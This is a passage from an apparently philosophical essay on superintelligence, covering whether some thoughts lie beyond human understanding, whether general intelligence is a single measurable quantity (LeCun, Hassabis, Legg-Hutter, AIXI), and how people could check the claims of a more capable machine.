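Impagliazzo was less cheerful in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking, which he says is often more valuable than the solution. He now expects AI to do much or most of the solving while people verify and explain the results, at least "until next year".

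### What the argument leaves standing

If Deutsch's argument is sound, a person could in principle understand anything a machine can. A machine might still find results that no human team, even with its own tools, would reach in a million years.

Understanding takes time too. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI system has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. If there were 500 and a specialist needed two weeks to understand each one, understanding them all would take about 19 years. More specialists could divide the work, but nobody would understand all of it. If the machine produced a new batch every month, the unread pile would keep growing, even though a person could understand any one manuscript in it.

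## Could there be thoughts that no human can understand?

Animals can't understand most of what people know. A rat can learn to turn right at every second junction in a maze, but the linguist Noam Chomsky points out that it can't learn to turn right only at prime-numbered junctions. Human brains evolved just as other animals' brains did, so by analogy there are probably truths that we can't understand either. If so, Deutsch is wrong to think that people can understand anything that can be understood, and a machine could have thoughts that nobody could explain to us.

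### The argument from animals

Bostrom gave a more detailed version of this argument in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a shortage of raw brainpower doesn't fully explain why animals lack complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, although most of these are in the cerebellum, a region mainly involved in movement. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is wired somewhat differently, and these fairly small changes greatly expanded what our species can do. Bostrom also pointed to people of normal intelligence who lack a particular talent, such as an ear for music. He concluded that such talents need specialized circuits, and that there may be other, equally useful talents that no human has.

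A superintelligence could plausibly have talents that humans lack, but it wouldn't necessarily have thoughts that we couldn't understand. Someone with no ear for music can still read a score, learn why some notes clash and use a device to check whether a singer is in tune. They miss the experience of hearing a melody, but they can understand a lot about it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an evolutionary reason to expect limits to human understanding, which Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) summarize and then dispute in *The end of science?*. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection doesn't favor abilities that don't help an animal survive and reproduce. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe, so it would be surprising if evolution had equipped us to do so. But they didn't need calculus or atomic theory either, and humans developed both. Boudry and colleagues imagine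 alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, having evolved among slow objects in weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

A common reply to the argument from animals is that people have crossed a threshold that no other species has. Human language is recursive, meaning that speakers can apply a rule to its own results. From "it is raining" they can make "Ann thinks it is raining", then "Bob doubts that Ann thinks it is raining", and so on without end. In 2002 Chomsky, Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion may be the only part of the language faculty that is unique to people. Boudry and colleagues, much like Deutsch, suggest that other animals may be to people with tools what adding machines are to universal computers. On this view, there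 is no step beyond humans comparable to the one from ape to human.

The threshold may be less sharp than this suggests. In 2022 researchers reported that two crows had learned to produce nested sequences of brackets about as well as young children, though others think a simpler kind of learning explains the result.

A more serious problem is that an endless supply of thoughts can still leave some out. The even numbers, for example, are infinite but include no odd numbers. Recursion lets people combine their concepts without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that they have, or could build, every basic concept another mind might start from.

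People also can't follow everything that the rules of their language allow. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but hardly anyone understands it at first. A reader with a pencil can break it into parts: the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. This works because each part makes sense on its own. A thought that couldn't be divided this way would be much harder to understand.

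### Built-in blind spots

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them. He thinks people do science with an inborn faculty that, like any other biological capacity, has limits. The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed more broadly in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* that every finite mind has built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This would apply to machines too, so a superintelligence might be unable to think some thoughts that people can.

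Fodor is right that every mind has a structure, but a fixed structure doesn't always restrict what a system can express. A piano's 88 keys can't play the notes between them, but the 26 letters of the alphabet can spell any English sentence, including ones nobody has thought of. Fodor would need to show that the brain's structure limits our thoughts the way a piano's keys limit its notes.

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), tried to identify a specific thing that humans can't understand. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property or theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, since armadillos are closed to arithmetic and people aren't. A property can be real and non-magical even if some minds are closed to it, just as electrons exist even though monkeys presumably can't conceive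 of them.

His example is consciousness. McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brain activity produces experience. He then argues that people can't form a concept of P by any of the methods they have:

1. Introspection doesn't reveal P. It shows people their own experiences, but not how the brain produces them.
2. Observing the brain doesn't reveal P either. The senses present objects in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain an experience.
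3. Inference from observations of the brain won't lead to P. Scientists form concepts of hidden things by extending what they observe, as when they thought of molecules as very small objects. They can explain the physical events in a brain by other physical events, so nothing they observe there would ever require P.

He adds that a full theory would have to cover bats, which find their way by echoes. People can't conceive of what navigating this way is like for a bat, so he thinks they couldn't understand a theory that explained it.

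The third step is the weakest. Theories can use concepts that don't resemble anything people can see, as modern physics does. McGinn could reply that these concepts still serve only to explain physical events. But scientists can study brains and experiences together, by recording what people report feeling while a scanner measures their brains, and look for a theory that connects the two. McGinn's argument doesn't rule out that such a theory could lead to P.

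McGinn later added the self and free will to his list of problems that people can't solve. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) dispute this strong form of closure. With Edis, they later objected that McGinn's evidence is mostly about how baffled people feel when they think about the mind and the brain. People have felt baffled by many theories that turned out to be correct.

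McGinn writes that our descendants would still be stumped by the mind-body problem however large their frontal lobes became, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve it might have to think about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. McGinn isn't sure that such a mind is possible. If he is right, a machine that thought like a person, only faster and with a better memory, would be as stuck as we are, because it would need a different way of forming concepts.

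### Would an untranslatable thought be a thought at all?

Some philosophers think the idea of a thought beyond human understanding is confused. The best-known argument for this view is in Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson assumes that people share concepts if they can translate each other's languages. A completely alien set of concepts would then belong to a language we couldn't translate at all.

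Suppose a machine prints long strings of symbols that nobody can translate. To treat them as language, we must assume that the machine has beliefs and means to express them. But we can hardly say that it has any detailed belief until we can translate some of what it prints. If we can't translate any of it, we seem to have no more reason to call the symbols language than to call the noise of a fan language.

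Davidson questions whether a chain of translators could reveal a language we can't translate. He imagines that English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no one can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us they were translating something we couldn't translate at all, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

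One could also say that the symbols express thoughts if they fit the evidence, whether or not we can read them. Davidson replies that fitting all possible evidence just means being true, so an alien set of concepts would be "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that we understand this combination. To say what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, an English speaker has to translate it, by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski built his account of truth on statements of this form. Davidson concludes that we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation.

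Davidson argues that partly alien concepts raise a similar problem. If a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a slightly different type of two-masted sailing boat, the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. We can only decide which by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. Davidson thinks we always need this background of agreement to understand anyone, so we could never judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours. But he doesn't conclude that everyone shares one set of concepts, because he thinks that if it makes no sense to say that they differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

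Davidson may well be right that we couldn't recognize a completely untranslatable mind. But a dog watching a mathematician at a blackboard has no reason to think the marks mean anything either. Davidson needs his controversial claim about truth and translation to conclude that an untranslatable mind couldn't exist.

Davidson's argument is also a weaker objection to the idea of a superintelligence than it first seems, because such a machine would probably talk to people in ordinary language about most things. If it also used a word that nobody could define, and its earthquake forecasts were right only when it was allowed to use that word in its reasoning, that would be good evidence that the word meant something. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally when it succeeds nearly everywhere else, and he gives no reason why people must always be able to repair the failure.

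### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel answered Davidson with an analogy. He imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine, so that they could never understand many truths that we can. If one of them argued that nothing could be beyond their understanding, that person would be wrong. In the same way, beings with much better minds than ours might understand truths that we never could. Nagel wrote that limiting the universe to what we can think about seems at first sight "crazily self-important" (quoted in Edward 2009, *Nagel on Conceivability*).

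This reply is powerful because the nine-year-olds could repeat Davidson's argument almost word for word, saying that they don't understand how a sentence could be true if nobody could translate it into their language. If the argument leads them to a false conclusion, we shouldn't trust it when we make it ourselves.

Edward objects that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, but never discusses Davidson's reason for doubting them, the appeal to Tarski. This is a fair criticism of Nagel's reading of Davidson. But we can sometimes know that an argument fails before we know which step is wrong, as with a proof that 1 = 2.

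The analogy depends on whether the nine-year-olds couldn't learn what we know. Nagel was quoted as saying that nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. A questioner on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, suggested that they might lack only time and information. Someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain for 60 years might eventually master the equations, but nobody can run that experiment. A lower age would make the example more secure, since people with the minds of two-year-olds surely couldn't learn electromagnetism. But they also couldn't wonder about the limits of their understanding, so they would be less like us.

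Edward offers an example that doesn't depend on missing concepts. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign when the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't understand how, even when the players demonstrate it on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, so every word of the explanation is familiar. Davidson could therefore accept that a superior being's truths might be beyond our understanding even if someone could translate all of them into English.

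Edward's example shows that being able to translate a statement isn't the same as understanding it. But the child may still be able to learn that it is true. To force checkmate in four moves, a player needs an answer to every possible reply on each of the opponent's three turns. If there are ten possible replies each time, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines of play. A patient child could check one a minute and finish in about 17 hours. The child would then know that the opponent couldn't escape, but might still not see why. The example therefore illustrates partial understanding better than it illustrates a truth that is completely out of reach.

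Nagel also claimed that anyone who thinks everything must be conceivable to us is an idealist, someone who thinks reality depends on minds. Edward disagrees in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, because someone could think that people can conceive of everything that exists and also that it would all still exist if every mind disappeared. Deutsch's optimism therefore doesn't commit him to idealism.

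### Asking the question

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks McGinn and Chomsky draw the wrong lesson from animals. A dog can't work out which numbers are prime, but it doesn't wonder about them either, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. According to Dennett, anyone who frames a question and declares it unanswerable will "set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

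Asking a question clearly often helps people answer it, but it doesn't guarantee that they can understand the answer. McGinn illustrates this by imagining a mind that can form concepts only by copying its sensations. It could see water boil and wonder why, but it could never understand the ordinary explanation, because that involves molecules, which it has never perceived. McGinn doesn't think human minds are like this.

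Dennett's point also doesn't apply to questions that people can't ask. Such questions may be the most likely place to find thoughts beyond us, but nobody can give an example of one, because that would mean asking it. McGinn's example is consciousness, which people can ask about, so his claim is easier to discuss but more exposed to Dennett's objection.

### Extending the mind

Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn and Chomsky confuse two ways a subject could be beyond us. People might be unable to form an accurate theory of it, or they might have an accurate theory but never find it intuitive. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, shows that a theory can be accurate without being intuitive. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on it, said nobody understands it.

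Quantum mechanics is hard to grasp intuitively partly because it calculates probabilities from numbers called amplitudes, which can be negative or complex. Each possible outcome has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size gives the outcome's probability. If a particle can reach a spot by two routes with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, either route alone gives a probability of 1/4. With both routes open, the amplitudes add up to zero and the particle never arrives. Ordinary probabilities don't cancel like this, so opening a second door to a room doesn't stop people from entering it.

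Physics students begin by trusting the mathematics. With experience they learn to guess roughly what a calculation will show, and to sense when a result is wrong before they can explain why. They develop this sense partly by comparing new ideas with things they already understand, such as water waves. These comparisons can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Newton had explained the motion of the planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Each comparison is imperfect, but together they can help people understand things far beyond what they could have grasped at the start.

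Tools also extend what people can represent. Scientists can model the climate with computers, which none of them could do unaided. Groups can also know more than any of their members. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle first detected in 2012, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community as a whole does. They want anyone who declares a mystery insoluble to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to a solution. Showing this would take detailed knowledge of the subject that is supposed to be beyond us.

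Neither this nor Deutsch's similar demand for a proof shows that every problem is soluble. The physicist David Wolpert is also less confident about the tools. In a 2022 essay, he argued that human language is a severely limited aid to thought, and that human mathematics may share its limits because people express it in language.

The argument is weaker when the tools do the thinking. People with a superintelligent machine might have a theory that gave perfect answers but that nobody understood, so the machine can't count as an aid to their understanding. Similarly, dividing an idea among a thousand people wouldn't help if it made sense only when one mind held all of it.

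### Between full understanding and none

Davidson's argument does not rule out thoughts that no human can understand, mainly because understanding can fail for some thoughts and not others, and because people can fail to understand even a correct translation. The comparison with animals is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it can't settle the matter because recursion and tools make people too different from other species. The case that people cannot understand consciousness in particular is much weaker. Nobody has shown that any specific truth is beyond human understanding.

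Most of these arguments treat understanding as all or nothing, which it rarely is. Boudry and colleagues suggest that reaching the limit of human knowledge would feel more like wading into a swamp than hitting a wall. Each step would take more effort than the last, but none would be impossible. They accept that eventually only a few people, or none, might be able to understand some theories.

Suppose a machine produced a new theory of how cells age. Biologists might soon be able to confirm its predictions and use it to choose a treatment. After some years they might be able to explain any one step, or describe roughly why the treatment worked, without understanding how the whole theory fit together. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess seem to have reached a similar point, since they could apply some of its ideas, but not reliably.

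Partial understanding can be enough for some purposes but not others. A doctor who knew only that the treatment worked could prescribe it to ordinary patients, but couldn't predict what it would do to someone with an unusual disease. A biologist who understood half the theory might be able to predict that and to notice when the machine had made a mistake.

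## Is general intelligence one quantity, of which a machine could have more?

When people call a machine more intelligent than a human, they seem to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, which every mind has to some degree. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees and thinks even human intelligence isn't general. He and Hassabis argued about this in public in December 2025, when LeCun was about to leave Meta.

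### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, where playing well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves. People don't have enough speed and memory for that, so "we suck at it". He also told an audience at Columbia University that people can consider only the problems they can imagine, as Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports. We may therefore seem general to ourselves because we never notice the problems we can't imagine.

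Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

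The distinction is real, but a system can very easily count as general if it is allowed "enough time and memory". This condition also seems to conflict with what Hassabis said in Davos a month later. If a brain could learn anything computable given enough time and memory, and thinking in 14 dimensions is computable, then only a lack of time or memory stops people from doing it. His two remarks are consistent if "truly beyond human" means beyond what a brain can do with the time and memory it has.

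### Counting the possible tasks

LeCun answered with a counting argument. A task can be treated as a rule that turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Three inputs can form 2^3 = 8 lists. A rule must answer yes or no for each list, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. In general, n inputs allow 2^(2^n) rules. For ten inputs, that is 2^1,024, or about 10^308.

LeCun applied this to the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, but the argument also works with far fewer inputs. If the brain's 10^14 synapses store about five bits each, it has at most 2^(5 × 10^14) different settings, and each setting lets it follow at most one rule. With 49 inputs there are 2^(2^49) possible rules, which is already more than the number of settings, because 2^49 is about 5.6 × 10^14. With 50 inputs, the brain could follow at most one rule in 2^(6 × 10^14), a number with more than 180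 trillion digits.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of these rules are long lists of random answers that nobody has any use for. Useful rules have some structure. For example, "Answer yes if most of the inputs are yes" takes one line to write, whether there are 50 inputs or 50 million. Even a machine could not find much of a pattern in the other rules, because in any given programming language, fewer than one rule in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its complete list of answers.

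The argument applies to machines as much as to people. A computer with a thousand times the brain's storage would run out of settings at 59 inputs instead of 49. By this standard nothing is general or ever will be, which is roughly what LeCun believes, so we can't use it to judge whether a machine is more general than a person. It would be more useful to know what share of structured problems people can solve, but nobody knows how to count structured problems.

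### Adaptability instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give up AGI as its goal. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a universal computer, which they don't think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, so people can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They question whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, but it isn't particularly hard today to write a program that plays much better.

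Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has this if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. The system doesn't have to be good at everything at once, and they expect the best results from specialists. For example, they think different systems should predict protein structures and do the laundry.

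One argument against treating general intelligence as a single quantity rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a learner faces an unknown rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no inputs. It has seen the answers for seven of the eight possible cases and has to guess the last. Of the 256 possible rules, exactly two fit the seven known answers, and one gives yes for the last case while the other gives no. So if all rules are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time, and no learner is better than any other. A learner can beat chance only if some rules are more likely than others, and the assumptions that help it with one kind of problem will hurt it with another.

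Goldfeder and colleagues use this theorem against any definition of intelligence that covers every computable task. But the theorem requires all rules to count equally. If simple rules count for more, some learners are better overall. They also argue that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, since almost nothing would be left for each. This would be convincing if tasks had nothing in common, but someone who has learned arithmetic can use it for cooking, navigation and bookkeeping. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but reply that tasks can also interfere with one another when a system learns them together. Both happen, and which matters more depends on the tasks.

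The new goal is closer to AGI than the paper's title suggests. A machine that could learn to outperform people at any human task would satisfy most definitions of AGI once it had done so. The other half of the definition, useful tasks that people can't do, is close to what Hassabis calls superintelligence. However, Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "utility" undefined, so it is unclear which of these tasks count. Learning speed has a similar problem. If one system learns a language in a day and a board game in a month, and another does the reverse, neither is the faster learner overall unless someone decides how to weight languages against games.

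LeCun's complaint is partly about the word "general". A commenter under *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and points out that most people would call that AGI.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly had attacked the idea of a single scale earlier, arguing in a 2017 Wired essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build it in or produce it with enormous amounts of training data. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after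 a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this standard. But Chollet's measure also needs a stated range of tasks, and he chose a human range. Goldfeder and colleagues say his definition is the closest to theirs, though they object to calling it general and to using people as the benchmark.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a fuller case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To get one overall number, someone has to divide mental work into types of task and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of doing this is arbitrary,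 and that an equally plausible alternative could give a very different result.

Suppose one system scores 95 out of 100 at predicting protein shapes and 10 at folding laundry, and another scores 60 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the second system has the higher average, 60 to 52.5. If protein prediction counts for 70%, the first system leads by 69.5 to 60. The first system ranks higher whenever protein prediction counts for more than about 59%, and nothing about either system shows which weighting is right.

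Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligences, which work much as human minds do, from strange ones, which work very differently. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and poor performance in others. Even in its best areas, it may combine great insight with mistakes that hardly anyone would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image-recognition programs as an example. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program labels it completely wrong. Critics have concluded that such programs never learned what the objects look like. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. On this view, the errors reveal a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, and we can infer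 little about the system's other abilities from one blind spot. For the same reason, a language model's high score on an IQ test is weak evidence that it can do anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "hyperintelligence" for both superintelligence and what she calls savant AI, which far exceeds people in some respects and falls well short of them in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems because developers would have to make them worse at some things and better at others to match a normal person. She warns that anyone who expects human-like AI before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

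Someone could accept all this and still believe in a single scale. If strengths and weaknesses balance out, an improving AI would have to pass through the human level overall, even if it never resembled a person, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that general intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

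They may underrate how well a single scale works for people. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have separate abilities rather than one general ability. But one of the best-established findings in psychology is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so one overall score predicts a good deal about how someone will do on other tests. Language models show a similar pattern. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which gives each model a single number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, and predicts results from the difference between them. This works only if the models that lead on one test tend to lead on the others.

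These correlations depend on the group tested, though. People have similar brains, and language models have similar designs and training. We can't use a scale that ranks language models well to place AlphaFold or a weather model, let alone a machine built on principles nobody has thought of yet.

A machine with very uneven abilities could still outperform people at everything. If the best person scores 100 on every task, for example, a machine whose scores range from 110 to 10,000 beats everyone on all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, but a difference in architecture doesn't guarantee that.

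### Every possible task at once

One response to the problem of choosing tasks is to include all of them and find a principled way to set the weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in 2007, and Genewein and colleagues, who include both of them, still use the result to explain what they mean by a continuum of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

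- π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a world together with a task. After each action, it gives the agent an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
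- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program for one game is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 20 bits, the first game has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second about 1/1,000,000, so the simpler game counts about a thousand times as much.

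This weighting deals with LeCun's random rules. A rule with 50 inputs and no structure needs a program of about 10^15 bits, so its weight is practically zero. There are many such rules, but all agents do equally badly on them on average, so they hardly affect which agent scores higher. The weighting also avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, because the rules no longer count equally.

Hutter had already described an agent, called AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI does the following:

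1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. Before it has seen anything, it considers simpler ones more probable, using the same weights as the measure.
2. It updates these probabilities to fit what it has observed.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the expected future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, and then starts again.

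One hypothesis about a button in AIXI's environment is that pressing it always gives a reward. Another, whose program is five bits longer, is that every third press fails. AIXI initially assigns the first hypothesis 2^5 = 32 times the probability of the second. If the third press fails, AIXI rules out the first. It doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because it will try an unfamiliar button whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

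AIXI has the best weighted average performance across environments, but an agent specialized for one environment can beat it there. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with the method that trains a language model, not with the finished model, which has already seen a lot of data.

If the Legg-Hutter measure is right, intelligence is one quantity. A chess program, a person and a superintelligence are all on the same scale, with AIXI at the top. But speed doesn't affect the score, because each environment waits for the agent to act. Vinge's example of weak superhumanity, a person sped up a million times, would score the same as that person at normal speed.

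### What is wrong with the measure

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score, because that requires knowing each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Finding the shortest program means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run forever, and Turing proved that no method can identify all the programs that do. AIXI can't be computed either. Since it models only computable environments, it can't model a world that contains itself. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2025 that extends the theory to agents that can.

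Researchers can run rough approximations of AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned some small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation to improve steadily. These limits show that people can't measure the quantity exactly, but it could still exist.

The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. A fixed program can translate between the two, so the choice changes K by at most the length of that translator. But K is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so with a 100-bit translator the weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

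*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a 2015 paper by Jan Leike and Hutter, showed that one can design the reference computer so that AIXI starts out almost certain that doing anything at all will end its rewards forever. As long as doing nothing brings a small reward, AIXI then does nothing, so it never gets the evidence that would correct this belief. With a suitable reference computer, any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

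Defenders of the measure would like to rule out such perverse computers and use a natural one, which seems reasonable because nobody would choose a perverse one by accident. However, there is no agreed way to identify the natural one, and two sensible choices could still rank the same agents differently.

The weights may also have little to do with what people care about. If it takes a million more bits to specify the job of running a hospital than to specify a guessing game, the hospital has 2^(−1,000,000) times the weight of the game. An agent that does well across all the simple environments would still learn to run a hospital if doing well in them required it to be an excellent learner. This is plausible for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but a real agent might be good at many tiny games and not much else.

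Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and suggest that one could restrict the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", though a strict version would lose many of AIXI's guarantees. Someone would also have to choose the tasks, and including every task was supposed to avoid that choice.

### What "more intelligent" can still mean

Even without a single scale, one system can be called more intelligent than another if it does at least as well on every task in a stated set and better on some. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, because no choice of weights could reverse the order. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so it was better across that set however much each ability counts.

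The set can't include every computable environment, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent beats another in this way across all of them. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards what the first did and gives the second nothing. For example, in an environment that gives a large reward for doing nothing at the start, a stone does better than a superintelligence that begins by looking around.

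Even for a small set of tasks, the comparison often gives no answer because each system wins some of them. If two systems are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that one of them wins all ten is only 1 in 512. When they split the tasks, people can still say which is better for a particular purpose if they state the weight they give each task. A laboratory that needs protein shapes and doesn't need help with laundry should choose the protein specialist. It also helps to say how much the weights would have to change to reverse the answer.

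Learning can be compared in the same way. If two systems start with the same knowledge and one needs fewer examples to master each task in the set, that system is the better learner of those tasks. This comparison keeps most of what Chollet and LeCun want without requiring an average over everything a mind might learn.

Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence don't require a scale that can rank any two minds. Kelly therefore goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless, though the phrase is clear only for a machine that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. Hassabis's stricter sense depends even less on such a scale, because it requires only abilities that people lack.

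Claims about amounts of intelligence are harder to defend. "A thousand times as intelligent as a person" means nothing without a unit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence also can't grow exponentially without a scale to measure it on, so nobody has defined the vertical axis in the familiar graph of an intelligence explosion. Good's argument doesn't need such a scale, because it requires only that each machine be better at designing machines than the last.

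## How could people tell that a machine had such a capability?

People can often check an answer they could never have found. In 2020 researchers split a 250-digit number called RSA-250 into its two prime factors, each 125 digits long. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a laptop does instantly and a person could do with a pencil in a few days.

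If a machine factored a 1,000-digit number of the same kind, anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors. The result would be good evidence that the machine had passed the aided limit, as long as whoever set the problem had kept the factors secret. People could learn little from it about the machine's concepts, because a large enough quantum computer could do the same with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994.

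### Questioning a machine that knows more than you

Many claims don't come with a proof that is easy to check. Take two graphs, meaning sets of numbered dots with lines joining some of them. They are isomorphic if the dots of one can be renumbered so that its lines join the same pairs as in the other. A machine can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering. To prove that they aren't, it seems to have to rule out every renumbering, and for 50 dots there are about 3 × 10^64.

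In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to test the second claim by asking questions. One round goes like this:

1. The examiner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, A or B.
2. The examiner renumbers its dots at random and shows the machine the result.
3. The machine says whether the shuffled graph came from A or B.
4. The examiner compares this answer with the coin toss.

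If graphs A and B are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough machine can always identify which. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent machine can only guess. A false claim that they differ therefore has a 1/2 chance of surviving one round and a 1/2^20 chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of surviving 20.

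The examiner needs no special ability and learns that the graphs differ, but not why. Ordinary software can compare most graphs quickly, so the example serves to illustrate the method. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a more complicated kind of questioning works for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical time. However, the claim has to be mathematically exact, so this kind of questioning can't test a machine's claim that a new tax would reduce poverty.

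### 722 manuscripts at once

Mathematicians already have more machine-generated claims to judge than they can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

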